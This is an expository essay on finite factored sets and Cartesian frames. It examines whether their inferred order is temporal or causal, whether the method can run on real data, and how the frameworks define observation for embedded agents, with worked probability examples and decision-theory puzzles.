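The two frameworks also left different kinds of work for others to do. Factored sets came with precise open problems, such as whether the theorem holds for infinite sets and whether an algorithm can decide which questions must come before which. A mathematician can work on the first of these without caring about agency, and a probability theorist who has never heard of MIRI can follow Mayer's paper on structural independence. The pure mathematics of Cartesian frames already existed as the theory of Chu spaces, so there was less for a mathematician to prove. The interpretation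 remained to be tested, which requires somebody to describe a real or imagined agent with a frame and see whether the result is better than what they had before.

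## Whether the inferred order is an order in time or cause

The best-known claim for finite factored sets is that the joint probabilities of two yes-or-no variables can reveal which one comes first. Pearl's method of inferring graphs can't do this, because it works from the independences among the variables it is given, and if two variables depend on each other, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. *A Theory of Structural Independence* calls graphs that permit exactly the same distributions a Markov equivalence class.

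The proof is short and correct. The dispute is over what "first" means in it.

### The proof for two bits

Let X and Y be questions whose answers are 0 or 1, and let V be "do the two answers differ?", also written X xor Y. Garrabrant proved that if X is orthogonal to V, and V is not constant, then X is strictly before Y in every factored set that could lie behind the observations:

1. Any two of X, Y and V settle the third. The factors that settle Y and V together therefore also settle X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V).
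2. X and V are orthogonal, so no factor in h(X) is in h(V). Every factor in h(X) must then be in h(Y), which means that X is before Y.
3. The same argument with X and V exchanged puts every factor of h(V) in h(Y).
4. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

X and V must both vary. If only X varies, Y is either always equal to X or always its opposite, so X and Y have the same history.

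Probability is needed only to decide from data whether X and V are orthogonal. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3, and Y is a copy of X that independent noise flips with probability 0.2.

| X | Y | V | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |

Summing the rows gives a probability of 0.38 that Y is 1 and 0.2 that V is 1. The probability that X and V are both 1 is 0.06, which equals 0.3 × 0.2, so X and V are independent. The probability that Y and V are both 1 is 0.14, while 0.38 × 0.2 is 0.076, so Y and V are dependent. Someone who saw only the four probabilities, and assumed the independence was not a coincidence, would conclude that X comes before Y.

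A graph with the arrow from Y to X can still produce this table if Y is 1 with probability 0.38, and X differs from Y about 37% of the time when Y is 1 and about 10% of the time when Y is 0. Pearl's method allows this graph, but Garrabrant's rules it out because the independence of X and V would then be a coincidence.

### Earlier methods and unequal error rates

Other researchers had found an order between two binary variables before 2021. In *Discovering causal structures in binary exclusive-or skew acyclic models*, Inazumi, Washio and colleagues (2012) assumed that each variable is some function of the earlier ones, with independent noise that sometimes flips the result. They proved that a variable comes last exactly when its probability of being 1, given all the others, is always q or 1 − q for some fixed q. In the table, Y meets this condition because its probability of being 1 is 0.2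 or 0.8, depending on X, while X does not because its probability of being 1 is about 0.10 or 0.63, depending on Y.

For two variables that depend on each other, this is Garrabrant's condition in another form. If Y is 1 with probability q when X is 0, and 1 − q when X is 1, then Y differs from X at the same rate either way, so V is independent of X. With more variables, the algorithm of Inazumi and colleagues finds the last variable in the order, removes it and repeats. They tried it on artificial and real data. A causal graph does need more than two variables if the only evidence is independence among them, but an assumption about the noise can make up for the missing variables.

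Garrabrant's two-variable inference succeeds only when the flip rate is the same for both values of X, though he doesn't assume that noise always works by flipping bits. In many real processes, the rates differ. If sprinklers leave a pavement wet 20% of the time when it isn't raining, and it is wet 90% of the time when it is, then rain and wetness disagree 20% of the time in dry weather and 10% of the time in rain. Neither variable is independent of whether they disagree, so no order can be inferred from this test.

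A third variable can help. In Garrabrant's second example, X, Y and V are as before and a further bit Z depends on Y in some noisy way. For instance, Z could be a test that reads 1 in 90% of cases where Y is 1 and in 5% of cases where Y is 0. Given Y, Z is independent of X and also of V, although it depends on both when Y is unknown. The theory then infers X before Y before Z. The second of these steps goes roughly as follows:

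1. Once Y is known, X and V determine each other. This ties their factors together, so the history of X given Y contains every factor in h(Y).
2. Z is orthogonal to X given Y, so once Y is known, Z uses no factor in h(Y).
3. With Y unknown, Z does share a factor with X, and that factor is in h(Y). Z can only depend on it through Y, so whatever can change Y can also change Z, and h(Z) contains all of h(Y).
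4. Y doesn't settle Z, so h(Z) also contains some other factor.

From X, Y and Z alone, Pearl's method would find a chain with Y in the middle but couldn't determine its direction. Adding V creates another problem. X and V together determine Y, so Y is independent of Z given X and V, and the method would remove the link between Y and Z. The factored-set method infers an order here that Pearl's method misses, even though the test's two error rates are different.

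### Fair bits

Paul Christiano gave the framework a general endorsement under Garrabrant's talk. The LessWrong user cousin_it later raised several objections there in 2021, including that fair bits satisfy the condition however they are related.

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let V indicate whether they agree. If both are 1 with probability a, then both are also 0 with probability a, so they agree with probability 2a. The probability that X is 1 and they agree is a, which is half of 2a, so X is independent of V. By the same calculation, Y is independent of V. Using the test both ways would put X strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, which is impossible.

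Garrabrant replied that the inference is meant for probabilities in general position, meaning that none of their independences is a coincidence. He and colleagues later made this more precise by proving that if an independence holds for every allowed distribution within some distance of the actual one, however small that distance, it holds for all allowed distributions. An arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can therefore break any coincidental independence.

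For example, if X is fair and the noise flips it 20% of the time, V is independent of both X and Y. If we raise the probability that X is 1 to 0.51, V stays exactly independent of X but not of Y, because the probability that Y and V are both 1 is 0.098, while the product of their separate probabilities is about 0.101. The order can then be inferred again, though it would take a lot of data to detect so small a dependence.

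The paper's illustration of this point contains a slip. It takes two fair coins and correctly notes that the first is independent of the xor of the two. It then makes the first coin slightly unfair and concludes that this independence is lost. But the first coin stays independent of the xor as long as the second coin is fair, so the second coin would have to be biased to break the independence.

The same gap appears in the other line of work. *Causal Discovery in a Binary Exclusive-or Skew Acyclic Model* (2014) calls it essential that no noise variable has probability 0 or 0.5. It compares this condition to one in methods for continuous data, which can find a causal direction only when the noise isn't normally distributed. Fair bits are therefore a known limit on this kind of inference, and factored sets are no worse than rival methods in this respect.

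The reply is less convincing when there is a reason for the even odds. A parent passes on either of two copies of a gene with equal probability because of how cells divide, and a researcher who treats the equal odds as an accident ignores that cause. Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to factored sets to deal with this, but he only sketched the idea.

### Bob's envelopes

In another objection, cousin_it accepts the mathematics but disputes the word "before". Suppose Bob opens ten envelopes and then tells Alice what is in three of them. If the contents of each envelope are a factor, the history of Alice's knowledge has three factors and the history of Bob's has ten. Alice's knowledge therefore counts as strictly before Bob's, even though she learned it later, from him.

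Garrabrant replied that the theory orders information, not the physical things that carry it. "What is in these three envelopes?" is a coarser question than "what is in all ten?", and he thinks Alice's knowledge, as a variable, is only its information. On this reading the result is harmless, because it means only that the contents of three envelopes are settled no later than the contents of all ten.

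But someone who asks whether Alice or Bob came first usually wants to know who told whom, and the theory can't determine this when the message is perfect. It sometimes can when the message is imperfect. If Bob tells Alice about all ten envelopes and she sometimes mishears him, her mishearing is a further factor. Her history is larger than his, so Bob comes before Alice, as one would expect. If he tells her about only three and she sometimes mishears, neither history contains the other, so neither comes first.

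The inferred order therefore tracks where new randomness enters. It matches the order in time when each event adds new randomness and loses nothing from the events before it. A person who hears part of a story and remembers that part correctly adds no randomness and loses the rest of the story, so the inferred order places them before the person who told it.

### A world that runs equally well backwards

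cousin_it also pointed out that a reversible world has many factorizations. In such a world the present determines the past as completely as it determines the future. We can see the problem in a world that consists of two bits and has only one step. At the start the bits are a and b. In the step, a stays the same and b becomes c = a xor b. Applying the same rule again would turn c back into b, so no information is lost.

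| Factors | History of b | History of c | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| the starting bits, a and b | {b} | {a, b} | b strictly before c |
| the final bits, a and c | {a, c} | {c} | c strictly before b |

The rule of this world gives no reason to prefer either row. If we take the final state as basic, "before" runs from the end of the process to the beginning.

In the Game of Life, Garrabrant's order matched ordinary time because he had chosen the starting cells as the factors. The example shows that the definition can represent time once someone has chosen suitable factors, but not that time can be derived from the theory without that choice.

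Garrabrant defends the word "time" with a property that doesn't mention factors. X is before Y exactly when everything orthogonal to Y is also orthogonal to X. If h(X) lies inside h(Y), a question that shares no factor with Y can't share one with X. Conversely, suppose everything orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X. Any factor in h(X), treated as a question, is not orthogonal to X, so it is not orthogonal to Y either and must be in h(Y). Knowing which questions are orthogonal is therefore enough to determine the order.

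This helps with the reversible world to the extent that we can learn from data what is orthogonal. Suppose a is 1 with probability 0.3 and b is 1 with probability 0.2, independently. Then a, c and b have the same probabilities as X, Y and V in the table of two bits, so a and b are independent but a and c are not. The data therefore fit the starting bits as factors and rule out the final bits. If all four states are equally likely, a and c are also independent, and the data fit either pair. The inferred order depends on the starting conditions being independent, so it would be reversed in a reversible world where the final bits happened to be independent instead.

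The closure property didn't resolve cousin_it's main worry, which was what a scientist could conclude after inferring that X is before Y. Garrabrant admitted that he had no great answer. The property does let the scientist conclude that whatever is useless for learning about Y, for structural reasons, is also useless for learning about X, but this is much less than people expect from hearing that one thing came before another.

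### Two variables with the same information

Most of this disagreement is about whether two variables that carry the same information can have different places in time. In Pearl's graphs they can, because a variable and its exact copy can be separate nodes. Under Garrabrant's variable non-realism, the variable and its copy are the same variable, with one place in the order.

The envelope example depends on whether Bob's knowledge is the same thing as the information it carries. Bob knows everything Alice knows, so his knowledge carries the same information as hers and his combined. It seems that Alice's knowledge can't come after that combination. Garrabrant identifies Bob's knowledge with the combination, so for him Alice's knowledge can't come after Bob's either. Someone who thinks of Bob's knowledge as a state of Bob's brain will reject this last step.

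Suppose air pressure drops on 30% of mornings, and a storm follows in the afternoon on exactly those days. A barometer shows each morning whether the pressure has dropped, but it is wrong 20% of the time, at random. Let X be "is there a storm?" and Y be "does the barometer show a drop?" X and Y again have the probabilities in the table, so the theory infers that the storm is strictly before the barometer reading. But the storm happens after the reading and doesn't cause it.

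Garrabrant can consistently answer that "will there be a storm?" and "has the pressure dropped?" are the same question in this setting, and that the drop comes before the reading. The two questions differ if the storm sometimes fails to arrive, because its failure becomes a factor of its own. In that case, the pressure is before both the storm and the reading, and neither of those is before the other, which is the ordinary causal picture. We could treat interventions the same way, by adding a factor for whether somebody tampers with the barometer, but someone first has to include that possibility in the set of worlds.

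The inference from data is harder to defend. If the storm failed to arrive on one day in a thousand, the probabilities would be almost the same as before. A researcher with a few hundred days of records would see no sign that the storm depends on whether storm and reading disagree, and would infer that the storm came first, when in fact neither did.

### Why grue makes the question worth having

The puzzle about blue and grue shows the drawback of letting variables with the same information differ in time, though doing so might seem easier given these problems.

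Suppose Goodman's symbols are green with probability 0.3 and, independently, show a 1 with probability 0.2. Since the grue symbols are the green 0s and the blue 1s, the three properties again fit the table, with colour as X, grueness as Y and the digit as V. Colour is independent of the digit, but grueness is not, since 38% of all symbols are grue, compared with 70% of the 1s. Colour and digit are therefore both strictly before grueness.

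Someone whose native language had words for grue and bleen, but none for blue and green, would get the same result from the same symbols, because the theory covers every way of dividing up the symbols and its result depends only on which of those divisions are independent. If a machine chose grueness and the digit independently and then computed the colour to print from them, the theory would correctly make grueness basic and colour derived.

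This works because a variable is nothing more than its information. If two variables with the same information could have different places in the order, the verdict on blue and grue would depend on something besides the data, such as which variables a person had written down. Garrabrant began by objecting that Pearl's method relies on that choice. These definitions therefore can't give us an order that both avoids depending on anyone's vocabulary and reliably puts Alice after Bob.

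The example also suggests that "before" is the wrong word. Colour is more basic than grueness in the sense that grueness depends on everything colour depends on and something else as well, but a symbol doesn't become blue and later become grue. The envelope objection doesn't count against a theory of which questions are basic, because it is natural to say that a question about three envelopes is more basic than one about ten. But if the theory is about time, it has to explain why Alice comes first.

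### What the later papers claim for "structural time"

Garrabrant and colleagues kept the definition and renamed the relation "structural time". Their interpretation is clearer than anything in the 2021 exchange. If the values of the factors become known one at a time, in any order, and h(X) is inside h(Y), then the value of X is always fixed before the value of Y or at the same moment. "Before" therefore means "settled no later than". This works well for the envelopes and for the storm, which was settled when the pressure dropped. But it takes the factors as given, so it doesn't help with the reversible world.

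They also claim that the closure property makes the name "philosophically justified", but leave the argument for this outside the paper's scope. Garrabrant had offered cousin_it the same property, so the doubt about what a scientist learns from it remains.

The strongest result linking structural time to causes is about causal graphs. When a causal graph is converted into a factored space, one node is strictly before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other, meaning that a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. *A Theory of Structural Independence* adds that d-separation fixes which nodes are joined and the direction of some arrows, and the ancestor relation fixes the remaining directions, so together they determine the whole graph. According to its abstract, the theory can be used to discover a causal direction "in a toy setting".

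This result doesn't justify the inference from two variables, however. If the pavement in the earlier graph "rain causes wet pavement" is wet 90% of the time in rain and 10% of the time otherwise, then rain and wetness disagree 10% of the time in either weather. Rain is therefore independent of the disagreement, and the two-variable test puts rain first. But the space built from that graph has a separate pavement factor for each kind of weather, so the history of the disagreement includes the rain factor. Rain and the disagreement are not orthogonal, and they are independent only because 90 and 10 add up to 100.

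We can get an order from the two variables only if we believe that a single source of noise acts the same way in both kinds of weather. That is easy to believe of a bit sent down a noisy wire. But a sprinkler can wet a pavement on a dry day and a tree can shelter it on a rainy one, so equal error rates there are more likely to be a coincidence.

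## Whether the method can be run on real data

Garrabrant called finite factored sets "powerful tools for inferring temporal relations" in the abstract of his 2021 paper. The examples supporting this claim, such as the one with two bits, are small enough to work through by hand. Applying the method to real data, such as patient records, would require a procedure that a computer could run, and nobody seems to have published one.

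### What the procedure would have to do

Suppose the records cover a few yes-or-no variables. Each combination of answers is one outcome, and the theory's questions are all the ways of partitioning the outcomes, including many that the researcher never wrote down. The procedure would have two stages:

1. For any three questions X, Y and Z, decide from the data whether X and Y are orthogonal given Z.
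2. Find every order that holds in all the factored sets that fit those decisions.

Garrabrant doesn't require the first stage to be complete. His proof for two bits uses only two facts, that X is orthogonal to V and that V varies. But a researcher has to know which facts to look for, and the method considers every partition to avoid relying on what a researcher happens to think of.

The number of partitions grows extremely fast with the number of outcomes. Four outcomes have 15 partitions, eight have 4,140, and sixteen, the number produced by only four binary variables, have about 10.5 billion.

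The work is less than these numbers suggest, because logic alone settles most of the judgements. Two yes-or-no questions whose answers both vary can be independent only if all four pairs of answers are possible, which takes at least four outcomes. Two bits give exactly four outcomes, so the only candidates are the questions that split them two and two, which are X, Y and V, and three tests, one for each pair, settle the remaining judgements.

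Something similar works for larger sets. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the history of a variable is the union of the histories of its individual values, so it is enough to compare yes-or-no questions within each subset of the outcomes, skipping cases where some pair of answers is impossible.

| Binary variables | Outcomes | Partitions | Choices of X, Y and Z | Tests that need data | Tests among the original variables |
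|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 15 | 3,375 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,140 | 71 billion | 20,853 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 10.5 billion | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | 17 billion | 24 |

The last column is for Pearl's approach, which uses only the independences among the variables it is given. Four variables form six pairs, and each pair has four possible sets of other variables to condition on.

A computer can run 17 billion simple tests, but five binary variables would need about 3 × 10²¹, so the practical limit for testing everything is around four variables.

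### A search that doesn't know when to stop

The second stage has a different problem, because a factored set that fits the observations can have more elements than there are outcomes. The space built from rain and wet pavement had eight elements for four outcomes. In his example with three bits, Garrabrant used a factored set of twelve elements to show that his facts were consistent, and a reader then found one with eight that also seems to fit. A brute-force search that reached twelve elements would have about 69 billion ways to match them to the eight outcomes for each choice of factors.

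If X fails to be before Y in some factored set that fits, a search through larger and larger sets will eventually find it. If X is before Y in all of them, the search goes on forever, because checking every set up to a given size doesn't rule out a counterexample among larger ones.

One of the open problems Garrabrant posted in July 2021 is to find a computable bound on how large a factored set the search has to consider. Some bound must exist, because a fixed set of outcomes gives rise to a fixed number of histories, and a factor matters only through which of those histories it belongs to. There are finitely many combinations, so beyond some size larger factored sets add nothing. But this argument doesn't give the size.

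Three other problems he posed bear on real data:

- **An efficient program for small examples.** This would be useful even without a general algorithm.
- **An axiomatization of orthogonality data.** This means a list of rules for which collections of orthogonality facts can come from a factored set. If the rules were complete and also covered "before", they would solve the stopping problem, because a computer could look for a proof and a counterexample at the same time and one of the two searches would have to succeed.
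- **The fundamental theorem for infinite sets with finitely many factors.** Mayer has since proved this.

The others appear to be open. In January 2023 Mayer wrote that he was writing up a proof that finite temporal inference is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers correctly in finite time. In August 2026 Mayer had five posts on LessWrong, none with a title about decidability or efficient inference. There also seems to be no public code for the general problem.

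He may have a proof that he never published. But a proof of decidability might not lead to a usable program, because the bound on the search could be far too large. Garrabrant was also mainly interested in questions other than inference from data, which may help explain the lack of progress.

### Judging independence from a finite sample

A working program would still need correct facts about independence, which data can't supply exactly. Even if X and V are independent, the proportions in a thousand records will be slightly off, so a researcher has to decide how large a discrepancy to ignore.

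In the earlier example, a bit is 1 with probability 0.51, and noise flips its copy Y 20% of the time. Y and V are only slightly dependent, since the probability that both are 1 differs from the product of their separate probabilities by about 0.003. With 1,000 records, the typical sampling error in that difference is about 0.006, so a test would usually miss the dependence. It would take about 16,000 records for the difference to be twice the sampling error.

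With the smaller sample, the researcher would usually conclude that V is orthogonal to both X and Y. As with fair bits, no factored set fits both facts, so the program would have nothing to return.

A test can also pass when it should fail. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.3, and the noise flips the copy 20% of the time when X is 0 and 22% of the time when X is 1. X and V are now dependent, so the two-variable inference shouldn't apply. But the discrepancy is about 0.004, which is too small to detect in most samples of 1,000. A researcher would then infer that X comes first, which the true probabilities don't support.

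Two variables require only three tests, which a person can check carefully one by one, but three variables require 20,853. If 5% of those involve a dependence too weak for the sample to show, about a thousand of the orthogonalities given to the program will be false. Conditioning makes weak dependences harder to detect, because each test can use only the records that match the evidence.

The assumption that independences aren't coincidences doesn't help here, because it rules out exact coincidences but doesn't make near ones rare. Someone who checks billions of possible independences will find many near coincidences.

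The data may also contain no temporal order to infer. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor. This model fits if the data contain no independences beyond those that logic guarantees. In that model, every question that varies has the same history, so none is strictly before another. The inference therefore needs a dataset that has some real independences and is large enough to distinguish them from weak dependences.

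One could score whole factored sets on how well they fit the data, with a penalty for extra factors, instead of relying on individual tests. Researchers already choose among causal graphs this way. Scoring would reduce the sampling problem, but the number of factored sets to score would still be enormous.

### Mayer's two quantities and their sum

The closest the later papers come to a demonstration is a short example in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. Someone observes two variables, V₁ and V₂, that belong to a larger causal model the observer can't see. V₁ turns out to be independent of V₁ + V₂, and Mayer concludes that V₁ is an ancestor of V₂.

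For instance, V₁ could be the amount of water pumped out of a tank each day and V₂ the change in the tank's contents. If a random amount of rain N falls in, then V₂ = N − V₁. The sum V₁ + V₂ is N, which does not depend on the pumping.

If the independence is not a coincidence, the proof for two bits also works with the sum in place of xor, and it shows that the history of V₁ is contained in the history of V₂. To infer arrows from histories, Mayer relies on V₁ having its own noise variable. That noise must also be in the history of V₂, and it can reach V₂ only through V₁, so a path of arrows leads from V₁ to V₂.

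The part about histories works for any values that can be combined and uncombined, as numbers can be by adding and subtracting. The proof is correct, but each of its assumptions would be hard to defend with real data.

The step from histories to arrows requires every variable to have some noise of its own. Mayer states this condition in a lemma but leaves it out of the example. Suppose a hidden variable T determines V₁ exactly and separately lowers V₂, so that V₂ = N − T. The sum V₁ + V₂ is still independent of V₁, but no arrow leads from V₁ to V₂, because they share a common cause, as the storm and the barometer do.

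The effect also has to be exactly one for one. If V₂ fell by two units for every unit increase in V₁, the sum would still depend on V₁, and the observer would have to think of testing V₂ + 2V₁ instead. In practice, that means fitting a line that predicts V₂ from V₁ and checking whether the leftover error is independent of V₁. As one reader noted under Garrabrant's talk, textbooks on causal inference already describe this method.

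The assumption of no coincidences can fail even when the data look ordinary. Suppose V₁ and N are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and V₂ = N − V₁. Then V₂ is independent of V₁ + V₂/2, so a line fits just as well in the other direction. V₂ and V₁ + V₂/2 both depend on V₁ and N, so their histories overlap and the theory counts their independence as a coincidence. An observer who sees only V₁ and V₂ also finds that V₁ is independent of V₁ + V₂, and can't tell which of the two independences is the coincidence.

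Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens with an earlier discovery method, published in 2017, that also relies on independences between functions of the variables. They note that it covers only two binary variables, whereas factored space models can describe any number of discrete ones. But they don't provide an algorithm that does for many variables what Lee and Spekkens did for two. The 2012 algorithm of Inazumi and colleagues handled several binary variables and ran on real data, but it required a stronger assumption about noise.

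Mayer lists causal discovery under further work and is confident that his theorem will help with it. His example supports this in principle. Whether the theorem helps in practice depends on finding independences that matter in data people care about, and nobody has yet reported any.

### Reber's question

In January 2023, David Reber asked about applying the theory to video and language models. He wanted to know whether anyone was looking for an efficient algorithm that could discover a dozen causal variables, or hundreds, from data. He also asked whether the theory had lessons that could be added to existing work on learning causal variables.

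Mayer's reply, that efficient inference would probably come after decidability, dealt only with the first part. The second, which needed no algorithm, went unanswered.

A dozen binary variables have 4,096 outcomes, and the number of tests that would need data has more than 2,800 digits. Any efficient algorithm would have to ignore nearly all of them. It could, for example, consider only the twelve variables and the xor of each pair, 78 questions in all. That is easy to compute, but it brings back the dependence on somebody's choice of variables that Garrabrant set out to remove. This seems to me the central difficulty, and faster code wouldn't solve it.

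The problem is worse for video and language models, because raw observations, such as the exact pixels of a film frame, hardly ever repeat. A researcher therefore can't estimate the probability of a single outcome, let alone test whether questions about outcomes are independent. Learning from such data requires assumptions about which observations count as similar, and a factored set doesn't provide any.

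Mayer thinks the theory very likely extends to discrete-time processes in which each state depends on earlier ones. He finds it unclear how to extend it to continuous time, because if only the probabilities between two moments are changed, the result is generally no longer the same kind of process.

### What researchers do with neural networks instead

Causal representation learning, which uses neural networks to recover causal variables from raw data, is the field closest to what Reber wanted. Independence alone isn't enough to identify the variables here either. If two independent normal variables have equal variance, rotating them by any angle gives another independent pair, so researchers can't tell from passive data which pair is the original. They usually add information, such as data from interventions or from several environments, and get guarantees only when their assumptions hold.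 The work on text-to-image models that Reber described is a small success of this kind.

In causal abstraction, a researcher starts with a simple causal model and checks whether a trained network implements it. Suppose a network adds three digits, and the hypothesis is that certain activations store the sum of the first two. The researcher runs the network on 2 + 3 + 1 and on 4 + 4 + 1, then copies those activations from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run's answer changes from 6 to 9. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied causal abstraction to neural networks in 2021, the year finite factored sets appeared. In 2026 researchers were still working on how to validate the field's metrics, so a good score on one of them doesn't yet settle what a network is doing.

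The test with three digits needs only a few runs of the network. It doesn't have to infer order from passive observation, because anyone who has a network's weights can change its activations and see what happens. Factored sets are meant for situations where no experiment is possible. Causal abstraction doesn't supply the hypothesis, though. Somebody has to guess that the network stores the sum of the first two digits, and a good theory of which variables are natural would help with the guess.

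Causal abstraction keeps the detailed model and the simple one separate and relates them through a transformation. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that it does so because causal graphs have trouble with exact functions, a problem that a factored space avoids. They say they are interested in applying these ideas to interpretability, but write that "we do not develop this here".

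## Whether the frameworks advanced the theory of embedded agents

Garrabrant was more interested in describing agents that are part of the world they act on than in inferring time from data, so embedded agency is the fairest area in which to judge the frameworks. Their best result there is a definition of what it means for such an agent to observe something. Observation is hard to define when other parts of the world can predict the agent, because the agent's choice may then affect what it sees, or affect what happens in situations where it would have seen something else.

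### Seeing rain, in a Cartesian frame

Near the end of the 2020 series, Garrabrant compared eight equivalent definitions of observing. In the original one, an agent can observe whether it rains if it has an option for every plan of the form "do this if it rains, do that if it doesn't". Two of the others show most clearly what he was trying to define.

Under one definition, an agent observes the weather if we can split it into one agent that can assume rain and another that can assume sun, then recover the original agent by combining their choices. For example, if each of the two can either carry an umbrella or not, taking a choice from each gives four combinations. The slides *Cartesian Frames* show that these are exactly the four rows of the umbrella table for an agent that knows the weather.

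Under the other definition, an agent observes the weather if it is equivalent to a team of two. One member decides about the umbrella if it rains and has no effect on anything if it is sunny, and the other does the reverse.

These definitions correspond to two attitudes to evidence. When most of us learn that it is raining, we discard the sunny worlds and decide what to do in those that remain. Garrabrant calls this updateful. An updateless agent still considers the sunny worlds but knows that what it chooses to do in the rain makes no difference there. Garrabrant proved that the two attitudes agree whenever the observation is perfect. He preferred the team definition because it works better with imperfect observation, since a team member with a very small effect on sunny worlds still makes sense.

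Frames can also describe an agent that learns over time. Suppose Alice plays chess against Bob and her options are complete plans for the game. Her first move can't depend on Bob's first reply, so many of the conditional plans that the definition of observation requires don't exist, and she doesn't count as observing the reply. If we treat her first move as part of the environment, the remaining agent does observe it. Repeating this for each move gives a sequence of agents that control less and observe more. This models the passage of time well, although whoever builds the frames has to supply the order of the moves.

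### The agent that raises a hand

In a factored set, an agent's choice is just another question, A, and W is the question of how the things it cares about turn out. A observes an event if it meets two conditions:

- A is orthogonal to whether the event happens.
- Given that the event doesn't happen, A is orthogonal to W.

An agent can safely act as if an event has happened if it can't change whether the event happens and its actions make no difference when the event doesn't happen.

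An agent can observe the answer to a whole question, such as how a coin lands, only if its choice is orthogonal to the coin and splits into one part for heads and one for tails. The part for heads must be orthogonal to W given tails, and the part for tails must be orthogonal to W given heads.

In Garrabrant's example, an agent raises its left or right hand while a coin lands heads or tails. If the agent can't see the coin, the factors are the coin and the choice of hand. To observe the coin, the agent would need a choice that divides into two parts, one that affects the hand only if the coin lands heads and one that affects it only if the coin lands tails. A choice between two options can't be divided into smaller pieces, so one of the parts has to be the whole choice. The whole choice affects which hand goes up however the coin lands, so the agent doesn't observe the coin.

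Now let the agent see the coin. It has four policies, such as "left on heads, right on tails", and we need three factors:

- the coin;
- A_H, the hand it would raise on heads;
- A_T, the hand it would raise on tails.

W covers the coin and the hand that actually goes up.

| What is known | History of A_H | History of A_T | History of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | {A_H} | {A_T} | {A_H} |
| tails | {A_H} | {A_T} | {A_T} |

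A_H shares no factor with W given tails, and A_T shares none with W given heads. The policy is also orthogonal to the coin, so this agent observes the coin.

The result holds only if W leaves out what the agent would have done had the coin landed the other way. If anything the agent cares about depends on that, the histories overlap and the agent no longer observes the coin in the formal sense, even though it can see the coin.

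### Two problems where seeing is not enough

Garrabrant tested the definition on two well-known puzzles about prediction. In Gary Drescher's transparent Newcomb problem, you can see inside two boxes. The small one holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the large one only if it expects you to leave the small box when you see the large one full.

Suppose the predictor is perfect and you would take both boxes if the large one were empty. If you would also take both on seeing the million, you will find the large box empty and leave with $1,000, not the $1,001,000 you might expect from reasoning that the money is already there. Your policy is in the history of whether the box is full, so it isn't orthogonal to that event. You can therefore see a full box without observing it in Garrabrant's sense. The other condition for observing holds in this version, because an empty box already settles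 what your policy was.

Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging fails differently. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays you $10,000 only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 |
| refuse | $0 | $0 |

Your policy doesn't influence the coin, so the condition that failed in transparent Newcomb holds here. But given heads, your policy determines whether you get $10,000, so it isn't orthogonal to what you care about. You therefore don't observe that the coin landed tails.

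Cartesian frames already give the same verdicts as the factored-set version. In the table for counterfactual mugging, an agent that observed tails would need a row in which it loses $100 on tails and gets nothing on heads, and no such row exists. In transparent Newcomb, the agent controls whether the box is full, and an agent cannot observe what it controls. The factored-set version also explains the verdicts by distinguishing between influencing the evidence and influencing the worlds where the evidence would have been different.

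Garrabrant's analysis clarifies when it is safe to treat what you see as settled, but not what to do when it isn't. In counterfactual mugging, the usual argument for paying the mugger is that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average before the coin toss, and Nesov's readers could already make that argument in 2009. Someone who thinks you should keep your $100 once you know the coin landed tails can accept the whole analysis and say that Garrabrant has defined "observe" too strictly.

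The definition also needs a factored set as input. We could reach the verdict on the mugging only because we already knew that the payment on heads depends on the policy. An agent inside the world would have to work that out.

The 2021 paper *Cartesian Frames* has the same difficulty with the ordinary Newcomb's problem. It uses a table with the two choices as rows and a full or empty closed box as columns, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column. But if the predictor is perfect, two of the four cells can never happen. We could instead draw a table with one column, where taking one box leads to $1 million and taking both leads to $1,000, so taking one box is better. Most of the dispute about Newcomb's problem is over which table to use, and a frame doesn't settle that. *Cartesian Frames* doesn't claim to settle it, since it describes its work as a step back from evaluating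 acts to describing them.

### Counterfactability

Garrabrant's last LessWrong post tagged *Finite Factored Sets* is "Counterfactability", published on 7 November 2022 and mostly written about a year earlier. It is about when a question such as "what if this had happened?" has a clear answer, and it partly supplies the "do" operator that van Merwijk had asked about in March 2022.

An event is counterfactable, relative to W, if it screens off its own history from W. Once we know that the event happened, learning how it came about gives no more information about W. To imagine the event happening in some world, we take any element in which it happens, copy that element's values for the factors in the event's history into the world, and leave the other factors unchanged. The result for W is the same whichever element we copy from.

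This gives a test for the ambiguous instruction to set the mean of two coins to ½. If W is only a noisy reading of the mean, it doesn't matter whether we choose (0, 1) or (1, 0), so the event is counterfactable. If W includes the first coin, the choice matters, and the event isn't counterfactable because it doesn't specify which coin is 0 and which is 1. The event "the coins show (0, 1)" does specify this, so it is counterfactable.

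When an event isn't counterfactable, Garrabrant proposes replacing it with a more specific event that is. The replacement must not come later than the original event, so we add only details that were involved in producing the original. He then showed that the two standard schools of decision theory differ in how they choose the replacement. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what you would expect on learning you had done it, and causal decision theory evaluates it by what it would bring about.

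The rain and pavement model shows the difference when we suppose that the pavement is wet.

- The evidential method picks at random, in proportion to probability, among the complete ways for the pavement to have become wet. This gives the same answer as seeing a wet pavement, about a 79% chance of rain.
- The causal method picks "the pavement would be wet whatever the weather". This gives the same answer as hosing the pavement down, a 30% chance of rain.

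If an event is already counterfactable, learning that it happened changes the probabilities for W in the same way as making it happen. This is because the event concerns only the factors in its own history, and once it has happened, W depends only on the other factors. The two schools therefore recommend the same act whenever every available act is counterfactable, at least in the versions Garrabrant considered, where the agent chooses a policy without making any observations.

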